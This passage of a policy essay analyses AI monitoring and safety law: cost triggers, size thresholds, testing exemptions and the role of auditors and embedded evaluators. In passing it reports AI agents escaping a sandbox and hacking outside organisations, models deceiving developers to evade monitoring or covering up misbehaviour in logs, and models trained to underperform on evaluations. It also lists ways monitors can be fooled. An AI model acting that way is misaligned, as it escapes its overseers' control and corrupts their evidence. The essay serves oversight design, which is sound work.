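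According to the paper, someone who wanted a model that could design pathogens could use the test as a training signal, rewarding the model each time its score rose. This risk conflicts with the promise to give every firm access to the test. A vendor could reduce the risk by running the test on its own computers and reporting only a pass or a fail.

An honest company might also train its model to do badly on the test. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier replied that firms would have little reason to change their behaviour, since the tool would only take over their compliance tasks. That may be true of a tool that compiles reports, but under the sample bill a developer could freely export any model that tested as harmless, so it would have a strong reason to train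 for that result.

### How soon the price might reach the ceiling

Suppose an evaluation costs $300,000 today, a figure chosen only for illustration. The price would have to fall 30-fold to reach $10,000. If it fell by the same factor every year, the wait would be

months = 12 × ln(30) / ln(yearly factor)

Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, give the most optimistic rate in the table below. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

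| Yearly fall in price | Wait until $10,000 | Price after 18 months | Price after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 16 months | $6,400 | $140 |
| 4.7-fold | 26 months | $29,400 | $2,900 |
| Threefold | 37 months | $57,700 | $11,100 |

The threefold rate is cautious but has some basis. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. The wait also depends on the starting cost. If an evaluation now costs $1 million including overhead, a hypothetical figure from O'Keefe, the wait would be about 22 months at the 13-fold rate and 50 months at the threefold rate.

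Evaluation costs may not follow the benchmark trend. The price of a fixed score falls because buyers can switch to a newer, cheaper model that does equally well. A developer testing its latest model has to run that model, so it can't switch. The software that sets the tasks and grades the answers may get cheaper at Epoch's rate while the model under test stays as expensive as frontier models usually are. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) writes that thoroughly evaluating the newest abilities costs millions of dollars a year, but that many people can use the same abilities cheaply soon afterwards.

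Any human work left in the evaluation would also limit how far the price could fall. If $15,000 of the original $300,000 paid for experts whom software couldn't replace, the price would never reach $10,000, however cheap computing became. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person's approval, and that their cost probably falls much more slowly. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

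Many automated tests already cost less than $10,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for a single pass over one set of software tasks with the most expensive of three frontier models. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left out one combination of model and web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison of agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. A statute that capped the price of "an evaluation" would have to define how much testing that included.

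None of those benchmarks measures whether an amateur could make a pathogen, so the accuracy requirement will probably delay the trigger longer than the price ceiling. Lowering the price can also make a test less accurate. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that tests with modest limits on computing power can understate how well a model performs on hacking tasks. A vendor trying to keep its test under $10,000 might stop the model early, and a dangerous model would then look safe. The 1% limit on misses should exclude such a test, but only if officials check the test against harder and longer ones that cost far more than the ceiling.

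### What the ceiling leaves out

A caption in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes regulated firms as "guaranteed to always have compliance costs below P", where P is the price set in the trigger. The sample clause would not guarantee this, because it caps the vendor's price but not the developer's own overhead, such as the staff who prepare the model for testing and deal with the results. O'Keefe's $1 million figure included overhead, so comparing it with a vendor's price of $10,000 exaggerates the saving.

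The clause also caps the price of each evaluation without limiting how many a developer needs. A company that tested four models every week would run about 200 evaluations a year, which would cost $2 million at $10,000 each. That is trivial for OpenAI, but it would be nearly a fifth of the training bill for a firm that had spent just over $10 million on computing power to train its model. Testing that often is plausible if the law requires a new test after every major change to a model. A legislature that wanted to limit the burden could cap the total yearly cost, perhaps as a share of what the developer spends on computing.

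A ceiling per evaluation fits monitoring even less well, because a monitor works continuously. If checking a session cost one cent, a developer with a million sessions a day would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A cap of one cent per session would sound very strict but still allow that expense. Only the yearly total would give a developer a good idea of what it will pay for monitoring.

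Prices could also rise after the duty begins. Under the sample clause, the Secretary makes one finding and the bill takes effect a month later, with no provision for a vendor that then doubles its price. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in price may not last. The clause also doesn't require anyone to retest the tool, although one that met the error limits for one generation of models might fail on the next.

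If the price goes above the ceiling, it would be safer to keep the duty in force and let developers use another reasonable method until the price comes down than to suspend the duty. Suspension would let a vendor switch off a safety law by raising its price or closing down. Competition would also help. When discussing safe harbours for firms that use approved tools, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might wait until several vendors qualify. The same condition would also suit a trigger for the duty, though vendors that all built on the same underlying model would be exposed to the same price rise.

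Even a perfect ceiling would leave out what developers lose by delaying a product or putting engineers on compliance instead of research. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge these opportunity costs, which may be larger than the fees. Rozenshtein doubted that fees were the main objection, at least for the big technology companies, since compliance costs are close to negligible for them. They may instead dislike what a regulation would make them do. O'Keefe welcomed debating that objection directly.

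### Who decides that the tool exists

The trigger works as intended only if an official makes the finding when the tool becomes available. O'Keefe and Frazier concede in their Lawfare essay that nothing in the sample text requires the Secretary of Commerce to do so, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law well beyond what legislators intended. This gap is serious while the White House prefers voluntary measures. A legislature could narrow it by requiring the Secretary to publish a finding with reasons every year, and to decide within a fixed period whenever someone submits a tool. O'Keefe expects that companies could challenge a finding in court, which might add further delay.

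Officials would also have trouble getting neutral evidence. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much a tool reduces costs, and harder to predict what real firms will save. Much of the information would come from vendors and developers, who have opposite interests. A vendor would gain customers who are legally required to comply, so it might quote a low introductory price or test its product on easy cases. A developer that wanted to delay the duty could insist that the tool didn't work on its systems, and outsiders could hardly check without access to them. Officials should therefore run their own trial and require the vendor to hold its price for some years.

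Rozenshtein asked why Silicon Valley would build a tool if doing so would bring the regulation into force. O'Keefe answered that antitrust law would probably forbid companies to agree not to build it, and that an outside firm could build one on top of an existing model, using an open-source model if necessary. Frazier thought government contracts would attract someone to build it. These answers are reasonable but incomplete. Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, but each developer could still decide on its own not to help. A vendor making a biology test might also need a model whose developer hasn't blocked questions about pathogens. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving such vendors early access to restricted AI, curated data and subsidised computing power.

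The leading developers have already built monitors for their own agents, but those monitors would not meet a condition that the tool be available to every covered firm. A developer could use an excellent monitor for years and, by declining to sell it, help keep a monitoring law from taking effect. Drafters could avoid this by starting the duty separately for any developer that already has a suitable tool, though this might discourage companies from building one.

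### If the danger comes first

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous ability could appear before the tool that makes compliance cheap. They find some reassurance in the idea that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That is plausible as a rough tendency, but a cheap, accurate test may be missing because nobody has paid to develop or validate it, even when models could do the work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not connected its existing monitors to the tests in which the attack began.

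O'Keefe told Rozenshtein that the trigger makes most sense where no catastrophe is likely before the compliance tool exists, and that society should be willing to spend a lot to prevent engineered pandemics because COVID cost trillions of dollars. Both points make pathogens a strange choice for the sample bill. The bill covers only models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train, so a $300,000 evaluation would add at most 3% to that. If there were a serious chance that the model could help somebody start a pandemic, 3% would be a modest price for finding out. A ceiling is easier to defend when the possible harm is moderate and many small firms would have to pay.

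Delaying a duty until compliance becomes cheap is hard to justify for monitoring the largest developers' internal agents. The danger has already appeared, and these developers already pay for monitors, so there is little reason to wait for a lower price. The delay would be more useful for a developer that has no monitor and would have to buy one.

Rozenshtein also raised the opposite objection, that Congress should not work on a duty that isn't worth its cost today and may never begin. O'Keefe replied that if the law is already in place, companies can expect a market for the tool and so have a reason to build it now. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely companies think the duty is to begin.

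### Subsidies, backstop dates and danger triggers

Regulators of car emissions have often set a deadline before anyone knew how to meet the standard, and left manufacturers to work it out. Rozenshtein asked why AI law shouldn't do the same. In their essay, O'Keefe and Frazier object that nobody can pick the right date when progress in AI is so uncertain. In the podcast, Frazier suggested combining the two approaches, which he said their paper had not considered. The duty would begin when the tool exists, or after a set period such as 18 months or three years if it still doesn't.

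If an evaluation cost $300,000 at first and its price fell 13-fold each year, it would reach the ceiling after 16 months, before an 18-month backstop took effect. If the price fell threefold each year, the 18-month backstop would start the duty while an evaluation still cost about $57,700. A three-year backstop would start it at about $11,100, barely above the ceiling. Legislators who feared early danger could choose the shorter period and accept the extra cost.

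A backstop date, when the duty begins even if the original trigger has not been met, is the most valuable change proposed to the original clause because it reverses developers' incentives. Under the original trigger, a company that dislikes the duty benefits as long as nobody builds the tool. With a backstop, the same company wants a cheap tool on the market before the date. An official who declined to make the finding could also delay the law only until then.

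Subsidies could protect smaller firms if the duty began before the price had fallen, and O'Keefe and Frazier mention them for that purpose. If the qualifying firms needed 200 evaluations a year in total, and the government paid everything above $10,000 per evaluation, the subsidy would cost $58 million a year at $300,000 an evaluation. It would cost about $2.6 million a year after one year of the 13-fold fall in price, or $18 million after one year of the threefold fall. The subsidy would therefore shrink by itself if the forecast of cheap compliance was right. But a vendor has little reason to cut its price while the government pays the difference, so the payment should fall on a schedule fixed in advance.

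Governments or donors could instead help create the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier list several measures, including an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a set standard. The buyer pays nothing if every attempt fails. An advance market commitment suits a pathogen test better than a subsidy would, because the main obstacle is the lack of an accurate automated test. It would also let a public body set the accuracy standard before any vendor had a product to defend.

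A legislature could also start the duty when AI first shows a dangerous capability, whatever compliance cost at that point. The trigger might be the first model that gives amateurs substantial help with pathogens, or the first agent that can break into a well-defended network. But detecting such a capability requires the kind of evaluation that would not be compulsory until the duty began, so a developer might avoid running the test that would trigger the duty. Public testers could run a cheaper, rougher test on each new model and set the threshold low, since a false alarm would only start the duty early.

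One statute can combine these conditions, with the duty beginning at the official finding, the backstop date or the sign of danger, whichever comes first. For monitoring, legislators could immediately apply the duty to developers that already run monitors, and keep the three conditions for firms that would have to buy one.

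## Size thresholds and exemptions

Legislators usually protect small firms with a size threshold, which is simpler than a duty that takes effect only once compliance is cheap. But a threshold can exempt a dangerous firm just because it earns little. A company that spends half a billion dollars a year on AI and sells almost nothing would face full duties in the EU, light ones in California and none under a proposal from Anthropic. The hardest exemption to defend is the one for testing before release, because a model under test can be more dangerous than one on sale, and its developer can usually afford a monitor.

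### What each threshold measures

Training computation is a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, which California's legislature values. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on updating the law's definitions, considering how early a developer can know whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can check.

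The figure doesn't measure how well a developer used the computation. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which can give the small model similar abilities much more cheaply. New York's original RAISE Act defined distillation, but the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not.

Revenue measures a firm's ability to pay but is weak evidence of danger. Development spending is evidence of both, since the money buys computation and researchers, and a firm that can raise it can probably afford a monitor. The monitor in the earlier example costs one cent a session and checks a million sessions a day, which comes to $3.65 million a year. That is 18% of revenue but only 0.7% of development spending for a firm with $20 million in revenue that spends $500 million on development.

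California's SB 942 uses user numbers to decide which developers must offer a detection tool. This makes sense for fake images that spread through the public, because user numbers measure reach. But user numbers are a poor guide to the danger of internal agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, not in public use.

### How the laws classify three firms

The EU's AI Act sets its size threshold mainly by training computation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models as carrying that risk, according to the Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

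California, New York and Illinois instead base their requirements on training compute and revenue. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write and follow a safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly audit, but only of these larger developers.

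The FRONTIER Act's size threshold combines revenue with spending, added up over 36 months. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that a developer could meet through either revenue or spending.

| Law or proposal | Training operations | Size test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
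| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion development spending |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion yearly AI research and development |

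Suppose three invented firms sell their models in all these places, and their revenue and spending have been steady for three years.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue | $200 million | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Yearly development spending | $300 million | $500 million | $10 billion |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
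| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered | Light duties | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Every test covers C, but only the EU's covers A. The laws differ most in how they treat B, which used nearly seven times as much computation as A and 40% as much as C. If computation is a fair proxy for danger, B's model is much closer to C's than to A's. The states still give B light duties because it sells so little. Even those duties are weakly enforced in New York, because the act's main fines apply only to large developers.

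New York's earlier test would probably have covered B. The earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a large developer as one that had spent over $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The change gave developers a uniform rule across states, but the spending test was the better measure.

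B's three-year totals of $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending put it in the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act. It would need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit, but not an independent verification organization. If B had started selling two years ago, its revenue would total $40 million and it would not qualify for the tier. A developer with no product would never enter either tier, however much it spent. This is a serious gap in a bill that covers internal use, because a company with nothing to sell may use its models only internally.

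The "or" in Anthropic's formula closes that gap, but its spending figure is too high to cover B. A high threshold is easier to justify in Anthropic's proposal than in a monitoring law because the proposal imposes heavier duties. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a power to block the release of any that fail safety tests. Running a monitor is much less of a burden. A monitoring law could use Anthropic's formula with a lower spending figure, perhaps $300 million a year, which is close to the yearly average implied by the FRONTIER Act's lower tier.

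The laws also differ in how soon they cover a growing firm. Suppose a developer that already meets the other tests starts earning $100 million a month in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first day of each month, so the developer would pass the $50 million threshold by February. California uses the previous calendar year, so it wouldn't count the developer as large until January 2028. AI companies can grow enormously in eleven months, so the monthly calculation is better.

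### How thresholds age

A computation threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more firms cross it, including many that are well behind the leaders. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so some dangerous models fall below it.

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter say they assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggest raising that threshold, considering capabilities as well as computation, and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Firm A would be an obvious candidate to contest it.

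Similarly, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, the Commission's research arm published six studies whose proposals included new thresholds for systemic risk and risk-based compliance tiers.

Raising the compute threshold tenfold would help only temporarily. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now.

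The opposite problem, that a threshold misses capable models, is more dangerous. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. In little more than a year, Firm A could then build a model as capable as those the American laws now cover and still fall outside all of those laws.

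Under the FRONTIER Act's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce may "increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." If those advances allowed a dangerous model to fall below the thresholds, the Under Secretary could not lower them to cover its developer.

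The limit is reasonable because an official who could lower the figures could extend the law to thousands of small firms that Congress never meant to regulate. But Congress could allow a reduction only after tests had found a specific dangerous ability in models below the threshold and the public had been notified. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, in either direction, so the Department of Technology's yearly advice may go unused. The legislature did acknowledge in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

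Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense for the same reason. Such a threshold would track danger more closely than a computation threshold does, but firms not already covered by the law would have no duty to run the capability tests. Computation could still trigger a cheap screening test, and the result would determine whether the full duties apply.

Firms may also try to stay below a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will train just under 10^26 operations or restructure to avoid the $500 million revenue threshold. Restructuring is the harder of the two, because the American laws count affiliates' revenue together. The FRONTIER Act creates a smaller incentive to cut safety budgets. It counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a firm approaching $1 billion could stay below the threshold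 longer by spending less on them. Excluding that spending from the total would remove this incentive.

### Lighter duties for small firms

Under the EU Code, small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, should have simpler ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting. The EU generally treats a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of no more than €50 million. Firm B could qualify with 200 employees, despite its half-billion-dollar budget.

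Small firms pose somewhat less danger, because a firm that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day has fewer chances of a disaster than one that runs a million. But each session is just as dangerous if the model and its permissions are the same, and monitoring fewer sessions also costs less. At one cent a session, the smaller firm would pay $100 a day. With the false positive rate of 0.1% used earlier, it would get about ten false alerts a day, which would take about 100 minutes to handle.

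A deadline for reviewing alerts would be the expensive part for a small firm. If the law required a person to look at every alert within 30 minutes, the firm would need someone available day and night, which takes at least four full-time employees for less than two hours of work a day. The fair concession is to relax the deadline but keep the duty to monitor. A small firm could let its software pause a flagged agent until a person arrives in the morning, or share an outside team of reviewers with other firms. European trading rules likewise scale the duty down without removing it.

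Exempting small firms could also waste most of the benefit, as it would have done with electronic truck logs.

### Models similar to one already tested

The EU Code exempts a signatory from outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full assessment. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the company must know of no difference that would make it riskier. Because the exemption depends on danger rather than money, even a company as rich as C can use it. It saves evaluators from repeating their work for every minor update.

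Exempting models with low ability scores makes sense for tests of what a model can do. A model that knows less biology than its predecessor is unlikely to give more help to someone making a pathogen. The exemption is less reliable for misconduct by agents, because a weaker model can behave worse. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash did far worse than the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Such an exemption could therefore exempt the model that most needs oversight.

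A monitoring law should use a model's similarity to an earlier one only to decide how much retesting the monitor needs after an update, never to allow the monitor to be switched off. It should also require each new model to be compared with the last one that outsiders fully tested. If developers could compare each model with the previous exempt one, ten small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had examined.

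### Models with downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, letting anyone download the models and run them on their own computers. The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. The American laws make no general exception for them. Under SB 53, making a model available for "modification" or "copying" counts as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

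A developer that publishes its model's weights should not be exempt from monitoring the agents it runs internally, which can break into other systems as easily as any rival's. But it can't monitor what other people do with the model on their own machines, so a law that required developers to monitor all use of their models would in effect ban downloadable ones. A legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly rather than impose it through a monitoring requirement.

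The more important gap concerns organisations that download a frontier model rather than train one. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A bank that downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and runs 100,000 agents on it has not trained a model, so the law places no duties on it. Yet the bank may be as dangerous as the developer and at least as able to pay for monitoring. A monitoring duty could cover any organisation that runs more than a certain number of agents on a frontier model, whoever trained it. It would still not reach individuals who run agents on their own hardware.

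### Research and testing before release

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The exemption matters little as long as universities can't afford to train models on the scale of Firm B's. It would matter more if training became much cheaper, because a university's agents are no safer than a company's.

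The American laws also contain two provisions that avoid discouraging testing. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report first. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring causes a critical safety incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Without that exception, developers would have to report every test that succeeded in provoking deception. Neither provision excuses a large developer from managing the risks of internal use.

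In California, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would be reportable only on other grounds, such as deception. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable.

The EU's exemption is broader and less clear. Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is "placed on the market or put into service". Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks this covers only activity before a system is first deployed, even if that deployment is inside the company. The exemption would then end once staff start using the system for their work, although Apollo is less sure how it applies to general-purpose models.

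Other parts of the law support a narrow exemption. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. According to Lexis+, a legal research service, the Commission has accepted that some duties relate to the development stage.

A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it can't cover everything an AI company calls research, because the Act treats product-oriented research differently. A model that a company uses to build its next product would not qualify. Pistillo bases the distinction on an analogy with EU chemicals law, which relaxes some rules for experiments done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne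 of a substance a year. By that analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it in isolation. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

The question became urgent after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt over whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

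If the lawyers are right, a model that a company never intends to sell could stay outside the Act permanently. The official's interpretation is better but still a poor basis for a monitoring duty. A monitor is most useful just before an agent escapes or in the first minutes afterwards, and under this interpretation the law applies only once the escape has had effects. A duty that began only then would not have required OpenAI to monitor its tests in July.

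The testing exemption benefits wealthy firms, since only the largest companies can afford to test the most capable models. The models they test are no safer, because a developer may remove safeguards and encourage an agent to hack during a test. The better argument for the exemption is that researchers need freedom to try things without asking a regulator first. Monitoring hardly interferes with that freedom, because researchers can start a monitored experiment without anyone's permission.

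A better boundary could be based on Pistillo's "controlled conditions." A law could exempt experiments with small models on isolated computers and require a monitor whenever a frontier model under test can run commands or reach a network. A developer's assurance that a sandbox is sealed should not be enough to qualify for the exemption, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one.

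## How compliance is checked and punished

A regulator could check compliance with most of a monitoring duty using records that a developer's computers already produce, but only an outside test can show whether the monitor works. Such tests are practical, since outside experts have run them at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the American state laws don't require them. The fines in those laws are too small to change a large developer's behaviour, while those in the EU's AI Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act are large enough if enforced.

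### What an inspector needs to find out

An inspector must verify that the monitor is installed, that it covers the activity the law names, that it detects misconduct, and that somebody acts on its alerts. Each fact needs its own evidence, and a dishonest developer could fake each in a different way.

| Fact to establish | Best evidence | How a developer could mislead the inspector |
|---|---|---|
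| The monitor is installed | Configuration records showing which version ran, and when | Switch it on only for the inspection |
| It covers the right activity | Coverage figures, compared with a separate count of agent sessions | Label risky work as something the law leaves out |
| It detects misconduct | Planted test cases that the developer has never seen | Tune the monitor to the cases from earlier tests |
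| Somebody acts on its alerts | Alert-handling logs, and planted alerts | Have staff close alerts without reading them |

Whether a developer has installed oversight tools is the easiest fact to check and the least informative. OpenAI had monitors in July 2026, but they weren't running on the tests from which its agents escaped, so an inspector who asked only about installation would have found no problem.

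A developer's own coverage figure isn't enough either, because a system that skips a session may also fail to count it. The company's computing records provide a separate count, since every session uses computing power that somebody has to budget for. If those records show a million sessions in a day and the monitor's log shows 940,000, the developer has to explain the other 60,000.

Two stress tests listed in METR's *Updates* show that outsiders can check whether a monitor works. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies had skilled staff and good reason to find these weaknesses themselves, so the results strongly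 support outside testing. But finding a way around a monitor doesn't measure how often an agent would evade it, so the regulator also needs a large set of planted cases.

Alert-handling logs should record when the monitor raised each alert, when a person opened it and what that person decided. Some failures are obvious from the times alone. A reviewer who closed 200 alerts in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have read them. Planted alerts are a better test of whether reviewers who do read their alerts make good decisions.

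This evidence is worth little if a person or an AI agent can edit the logs. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may start covering up their misbehaviour. A law could require developers to copy the records immediately to a system that neither the agents nor the staff under inspection can alter.

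### Auditors, verification organizations and embedded evaluators

The existing laws and proposals rely on several kinds of outside checker, which differ mainly in what they judge and how often.

| Checker | How often it reports | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Whether the developer kept to its own safeguards |
| Auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Yearly | The same, and the developer's internal controls |
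| Independent verification organization (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act | At least every six months | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
| METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No fixed schedule, but continuing access | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |

The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a developer to give a yearly auditor timely access to its records, staff and systems. The developer may make the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. That is reasonable for trade secrets but awkward for monitoring data, because nobody can check a million session records by reading them on a screen. The auditor would have to run its own software on the developer's computers.

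An IVO has the harder job of deciding whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same monitor.

The bill's reporting rules are better designed. An IVO sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened before officials see it. If the IVO decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplementary report. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

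An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The second rule has an exception for cases where the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO good reason to record every weakness it finds, and some reason to pad its reports with trivial ones.

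The largest developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licenses one with the capacity to take them on. If nobody qualifies, or an administration that dislikes the law licenses nobody, the duty never begins. The law would close this gap if it set a fixed date on which the department itself had to start assessing developers.

How much these checks should be trusted depends on what the checker could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, accepts fewer claims without checking them, and examines the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant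 deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and says that AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top half of its scale, are not yet feasible. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so some of them might gain from compulsory audits, but their admission that audits can't yet reach the top levels makes them more credible. Because of that limit, a statute can't sensibly require an auditor to certify that a developer has hidden nothing.

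Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A finding that a monitor caught 90% of planted cases would lapse once the developer replaced the monitor or the model it monitored. Without this rule, a yearly audit's findings could remain valid eleven months after the developer had abandoned the audited system.

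An embedded evaluator is more likely to notice such a change. In September, Amodei proposed that these evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators and auditing as separate elements of future legislation. Including both is sensible because an evaluator who works on site for months can see whether tired night staff dismiss alerts without investigating them, while an auditor can apply the same checklist to every company.

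Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. The ban on customer data would do little to hinder checks of a monitor on internal coding agents, but it would keep METR from checking how a monitor handles the public's conversations.

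A law would have to define "embedded evaluator" carefully, because Anthropic has three tiers of access. METR has the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest, in which evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A law that required only "access for outside evaluators" would let every developer offer only the lowest tier.

### Who chooses the checker, and who pays

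Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor answers to the government, and a bank can't replace one it dislikes. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Experts told Reuters that this is why they worry about evaluators' independence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the banking comparison is imperfect.

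For the yearly audit, the FRONTIER Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. But the developer chooses its auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. An audit firm with five clients that pay it equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left, which gives it a strong reason not to be the strictest firm in the market.

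Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. This would be easy to administer with only a handful of developers.

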